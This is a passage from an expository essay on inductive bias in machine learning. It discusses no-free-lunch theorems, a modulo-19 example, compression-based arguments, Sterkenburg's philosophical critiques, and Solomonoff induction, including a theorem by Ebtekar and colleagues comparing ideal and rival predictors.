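In the earlier example with arithmetic modulo 19, the learner has seen that f(x) = x at 4, 8 and 11, and has to predict f(0). The other 16 values of the function can each be any of 19 numbers, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, and the learner cannot use the data to tell them apart. Each possible value of f(0) is shared by 19¹⁵ of these functions, so any prediction for f(0) is right for exactly one in 19 of them.

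Averaged over all possible two-label problems, every learner gets exactly half of the unseen cases right. Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) credits the best-known version to Schaffer (1994) and Wolpert (1996).

Choosing a small hypothesis class does not avoid the problem. The straight lines and the odd cubic class from the earlier example each contain a function that fits, but the two functions disagree about f(0). Adding a fixed function to every line gives another class of the same size, and the lines and their shifted copies divide all the functions into 19¹⁷ separate classes of 361. Of these classes, 19¹⁶ contain exactly one function that fits the three observations, and the rest contain none. The fitting functions' predictions for f(0) are spread equally over the 19 possible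 values.

More data can rule out the odd class. If the truth is f(x) = x, a member of the odd class fits three observations only when their inputs add up to 4 modulo 19, as 4, 8 and 11 do. Only 51 of the 969 possible sets of three inputs meet this condition. But if the truth is the odd cubic, no line fits the observations on the other 918 sets. Even after 18 observations on the line f(x) = x, 19 functions still fit, one for each possible value at the last input.

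A preference for low-degree polynomials would favour the lines, but it is not a good general rule. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function that equals 0 for the ten inputs up to 9 and equals 10 for the rest. It is easy to describe, but no polynomial of degree below 10 matches it, because a polynomial that is zero at ten inputs but not everywhere must have degree at least 10.

### Why experience cannot supply the first bias

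Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the usual defence of a preference for simple functions, that it has worked before, faces the same counting problem. Suppose each past problem revealed its whole function, and every possible function has a number. The history of problems is then itself a function, from a problem's place in the sequence to the number of the function it revealed. If all such histories are equally likely, the past problems carry no information about the next one, and all 19¹⁹ functions remain equally likely.

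They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one fixed function, and each day it survives only if it gives the right output for that day's input. If the true function is f(x) = x and the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, every survivor's function returns those three inputs unchanged. When every function is equally common at the start, only one survivor in 19 passes the fourth test, which is no better than the original population would have done.

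A slight initial bias changes this. Suppose 1 per cent of the creatures start with f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. Three tests eliminate all but one in 6,859 of the rest, so creatures with f(x) = x make up 98.6 per cent of the survivors, and almost all the survivors pass the fourth test. If only one creature in a million started with f(x) = x, such creatures would still make up more than 99.99 per cent of the survivors after eight tests. Experience can therefore greatly strengthen a weak bias, but it cannot create one if the creatures start spread evenly over all functions.

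Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that life did not start from a uniform distribution, because molecules form simple computing mechanisms more often than complicated ones. This may well be true, but scientists learned it by induction, so using it to justify induction would be circular.

### Simplicity in data and in networks

Goldblum and colleagues reject the assumption that all datasets are equally likely. Almost all conceivable datasets are incompressible, so averaging over them amounts to testing learners on noise. They prove a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that makes the role of compression explicit. A classifier can serve as part of a compressed file, because labels to which it gives high probability need few bits. Random labels almost never have a short description, so a classifier that is itself short cannot fit them well. For n random labels in C categories, its average log loss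 on those labels is almost certainly at least

log C − (K log 2)/n

apart from small terms, where K is the length of the classifier's description in bits. With 50,000 labels in ten categories, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe cannot get its loss below about 2.16, compared with 2.30 for guessing.

Real data are far from random in this sense. A standard compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but only to 837 megabytes after Goldblum and colleagues shuffled the data. Recorded speech compressed to 8.4 gigabytes before shuffling and 9.7 gigabytes after. These results rule out a uniform source, but they do not show which prior would suit the data, since many very different sources produce compressible files.

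The team tested the match between networks and data more directly by training small convolutional networks on tabular data. They took classification problems such as predicting airline delays and turned each row of the table into an image with one pixel per feature. Convolutional networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, which is not true of these images. The networks still predicted well, and compression bounds like those of Lotfi and colleagues accounted for most of their performance. A bias that helps on both photographs and airline delays must be fairly general, although the problems came from a public collection, so people had already selected them as interesting.

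The team also measured which number sequences language models are more likely to produce. They generated sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with its complexity, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences higher probability than smaller versions did. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from human text, but GPT-2 networks with random weights also produced simple binary sequences far more often than complex ones. The GPT-2 test measured complexity by the length of the repeating block, so it shows a bias towards repetition, not towards short programs in general.

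Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge an important mismatch between Kolmogorov complexity and transformers, the networks behind these language models. A transformer does a limited amount of computation on each input, so many short programs take too long for it to run. A preference for short programs is therefore at best an approximate description of a transformer's prior.

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the findings, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". If the only reason to expect future data to be simple is that past data were simple, the meta-learning argument applies again. This objection matters more for justifying induction without prior assumptions than for explaining why today's networks work on today's data, because a measured match between the networks and the data is the right kind of evidence for that explanation.

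### Simplicity as a means to reliable learning

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2024) defends simplicity in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* without assuming that the world is simple. His argument starts from the equivalence between learnability and finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed to guarantee that a learner will come within a given error of the best function in its class is roughly proportional to the class's VC dimension. Sterkenburg concludes that a modeller should express existing beliefs about a problem in the simplest class possible, because the guarantee is then stronger.

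The guarantee is only about coming close to the best function in the class, which is little use if the class contains no good function. Prior knowledge therefore has to limit the push towards simplicity. Otherwise the best choice would always be a class with one function, which leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg accepts that nobody can justify the starting beliefs absolutely, but argues that this is normal in inquiry. People always begin with some beliefs that they do not seriously doubt, and they can still use a theory of learning to improve on those beliefs.

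This argument applies to the simplicity of classes, not of individual functions. In the modulo-19 example, the lines and the odd class are equally simple, so only prior knowledge can justify preferring the lines. Sterkenburg traces the point to Judea Pearl, who noted in 1978 that learning guarantees for short formulas would also hold for any set of equally many formulas. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann made a similar point in 2020 with an "Anti-Occam" learner, which chooses from a small class of complicated functions and has the same guarantee.

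The argument also doesn't explain the success of flexible models, because their hypothesis classes are far too large for it to give a useful guarantee. Structural risk minimisation extends the argument to a ranked sequence of classes, but the choice of ranking is again a prior.

### Solomonoff induction

A more ambitious answer is to use a prior that covers every possible computer program. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964, and Leonid Levin later gave it a rigorous form. The learner predicts a sequence of bits one at a time and pays the log loss on each. It combines many predictors in a Bayesian mixture, giving predictor i the weight wᵢ. If that predictor gives the whole sequence x a probability νᵢ(x), the mixture gives it

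ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x)

Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss is never more than log₂(1/wᵢ) bits above that of predictor i, whatever the sequence.

To set the weights, Solomonoff imagined feeding coin flips to a universal computer, which can run any program. Let M(x) be the probability that its output starts with x. The flips match a given program of ℓ bits with probability 2^(−ℓ), so M's total log loss is at most ℓ bits more than that program's, apart from a constant that depends on the computer. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a million bits perfectly, M's total log loss is about 1,000 bits, compared with a million for giving each bit probability 1/2.

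This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over all sequences of n bits, no learner has a total loss below n bits. But guessing by coin toss is a very short program, so M's loss never exceeds n by more than a constant. Its loss is a small, fixed amount above n on the great majority of sequences and far below n on the few with short descriptions, much like the second learner's in the eight-input example.

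Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter present Solomonoff's method as a gold standard for induction in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011). Wilson calls Solomonoff's method "maximally overparametrized" and uses it to illustrate how an unlimited hypothesis class can generalise. Wilson also obtains compression bounds by putting Solomonoff's prior into the Occam bound.

### Beating the ideal learner

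The weakness of the plain version is its constant penalty, which can be large relative to a specialised method that uses background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give the universal computer access to everything the learner already has, such as its files, software and internet connection. M_q is Solomonoff's predictor with access to this background information, q. A program can then be short because it retrieves a long text or a trained model with a one-line command.

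Their theorem compares M_q with any rival predictor p on any data x. Write L for total log loss, and let M_pq have access to the rival's code as well as q. The information that p contains about the data, beyond what is in q, is the amount by which access to p reduces the ideal learner's loss:

I_q(p) = L(M_q) − L(M_pq)

The theorem is

L(M_q) − L(p) ≤ I_q(p) + constant

where the constant depends only on the reference computer. The proof is short. A universal computer with access to the code of p can run it, so L(M_pq) is at most L(p) plus a constant. Substituting this into the definition of I_q(p) gives the result.

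For example, a rival with next year's stock prices in its code can beat M_q by a wide margin, and the theorem allows this because the rival's code contains that much information about the data. A rival with only 50 bits of such information can beat M_q by at most 50 bits plus the constant, however long its code is and however many predictions it makes.

This theorem depends heavily on its definition of information, so a second result is needed to make it meaningful. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if a program r uses q and random bits to design a predictor, the expected information in that predictor is at most the length of r plus a constant. Their inequality also implies that the chance of exceeding this limit by ten bits is below one in 1,000. If human engineers are computable processes whose knowledge is in q, they cannot expect to invent a predictor that does much better than M_q.

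This gives a reason to prefer f(x) = x in the modulo-19 example. A method that selects this function after one observation is easy to write. A method that selected the odd cubic before seeing all three observations would need equivalent information in its code. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore describe the bias as favouring accessible methods rather than simple ones. They claim that no realistic alternative will predict much better than M_q, but not that M_q will predict well.

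### The choice of language

Description length depends on the programming language, and Sterkenburg (2026) argues in *Solomonoff induction* that this undermines the idea of one universal simplicity prior. For any two universal computers, the shortest programs for the same data differ in length by at most a constant, since each computer can run a translator for the other. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. The three observations in the modulo-19 example contain only 12.7 bits, so a language that made the odd cubic 13 bits shorter relative to the line could outweigh all three.

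Sterkenburg also questions whether Solomonoff's theory depends on simplicity. One can write every Solomonoff prior as a mixture over a general class of predictors, using any of a wide range of weights. The prior is guaranteed to eventually learn any computable pattern because every predictor gets some weight, even if shorter ones do not get more.

Including the learner's languages in q partly answers this. If a better language is available, a short program can switch to it, so starting with the wrong one does little harm. But the theorem still has a hidden constant that depends on the reference computer. Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing a natural computer that makes the constant small, which is reasonable, but that choice is also made before seeing the data. The constant may determine the answer after three observations, though it hardly matters over a million predictions.

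### An ideal that no computer can run

Solomonoff's predictor is also uncomputable, and an argument the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows why no computable method can replace it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit that the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. Its log loss is then at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly. No computable predictor can therefore keep its total loss within a constant of every other computable predictor's.

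A computer can approximate Solomonoff's predictions by running many programs for a limited time. The approximations converge, but there is no general way to know how close they are at any point. Any approximation that stops after a computable time is a computable predictor, so it loses the guarantee that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for a suitably chosen universal computer. Calling a neural network an approximation is therefore uninformative unless one specifies the universal computer and how good the approximation is.

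In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), Sven Neth identifies a related conflict between two defences of Solomonoff prediction. Supporters answer the language problem by arguing that different Solomonoff priors converge in the long run, and the computability problem by proposing approximations. But different computable approximations do not always converge to the same predictions.

Ebtekar and colleagues reply that some approximations have useful properties. A predictor that runs all programs in parallel, giving less time to longer ones, competes well with every predictor that is both short and fast. The extra running time grows exponentially with the competing predictor's length, so competing with a 100-bit program could take around 10³⁰ times as long as running it. This answers the objection that approximation is meaningless for a fixed computer, but engineers could not build such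 a predictor.

The theorem also covers only log loss, not the error rates that most generalisation bounds for classifiers concern. If the learner must commit to 0 or 1 and the loss counts mistakes, Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which M_q is wrong every time. Either always guessing 0 or always guessing 1 would be right at least half the time, although neither rule contains appreciable information about the data. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally and hope to find a more general bound.

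### How much is known about real networks

Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence connecting their theorem to actual AI systems preliminary. They cite a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that random weights favour functions a narrow network can compute. Narrow networks can encode small circuits, but small circuits are not quite the same as short programs, and nobody has shown that the bias extends to all short programs or persists under practical training. They also cite a 2026 result by Arthur Jacot that, under certain assumptions, relates the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. It is unclear whether ordinary optimisers minimise Jacot's measure of weight size.

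Other researchers have tried to train universal prediction into networks directly. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues generated artificial data by running random programs with a time limit, and trained a network to predict the output. The network did well on inputs that were not in its training data. By the counting argument, the training data alone cannot explain this, so the network must have had a suitable bias before training. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore call for tests of the biases that architectures and algorithms have before training.

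Sterkenburg doubts the link that Mingard and colleagues draw between Solomonoff induction and their measurements of simplicity bias. Their networks' prior resembles the one implied by a particular compression method, Lempel–Ziv, and seems to match much real data. Sterkenburg considers this a possibly significant finding about one inductive bias, but sees no benefit in treating that bias as a stand-in for a universal prior. On this view, researchers must still find out which kinds of data suit the bias.
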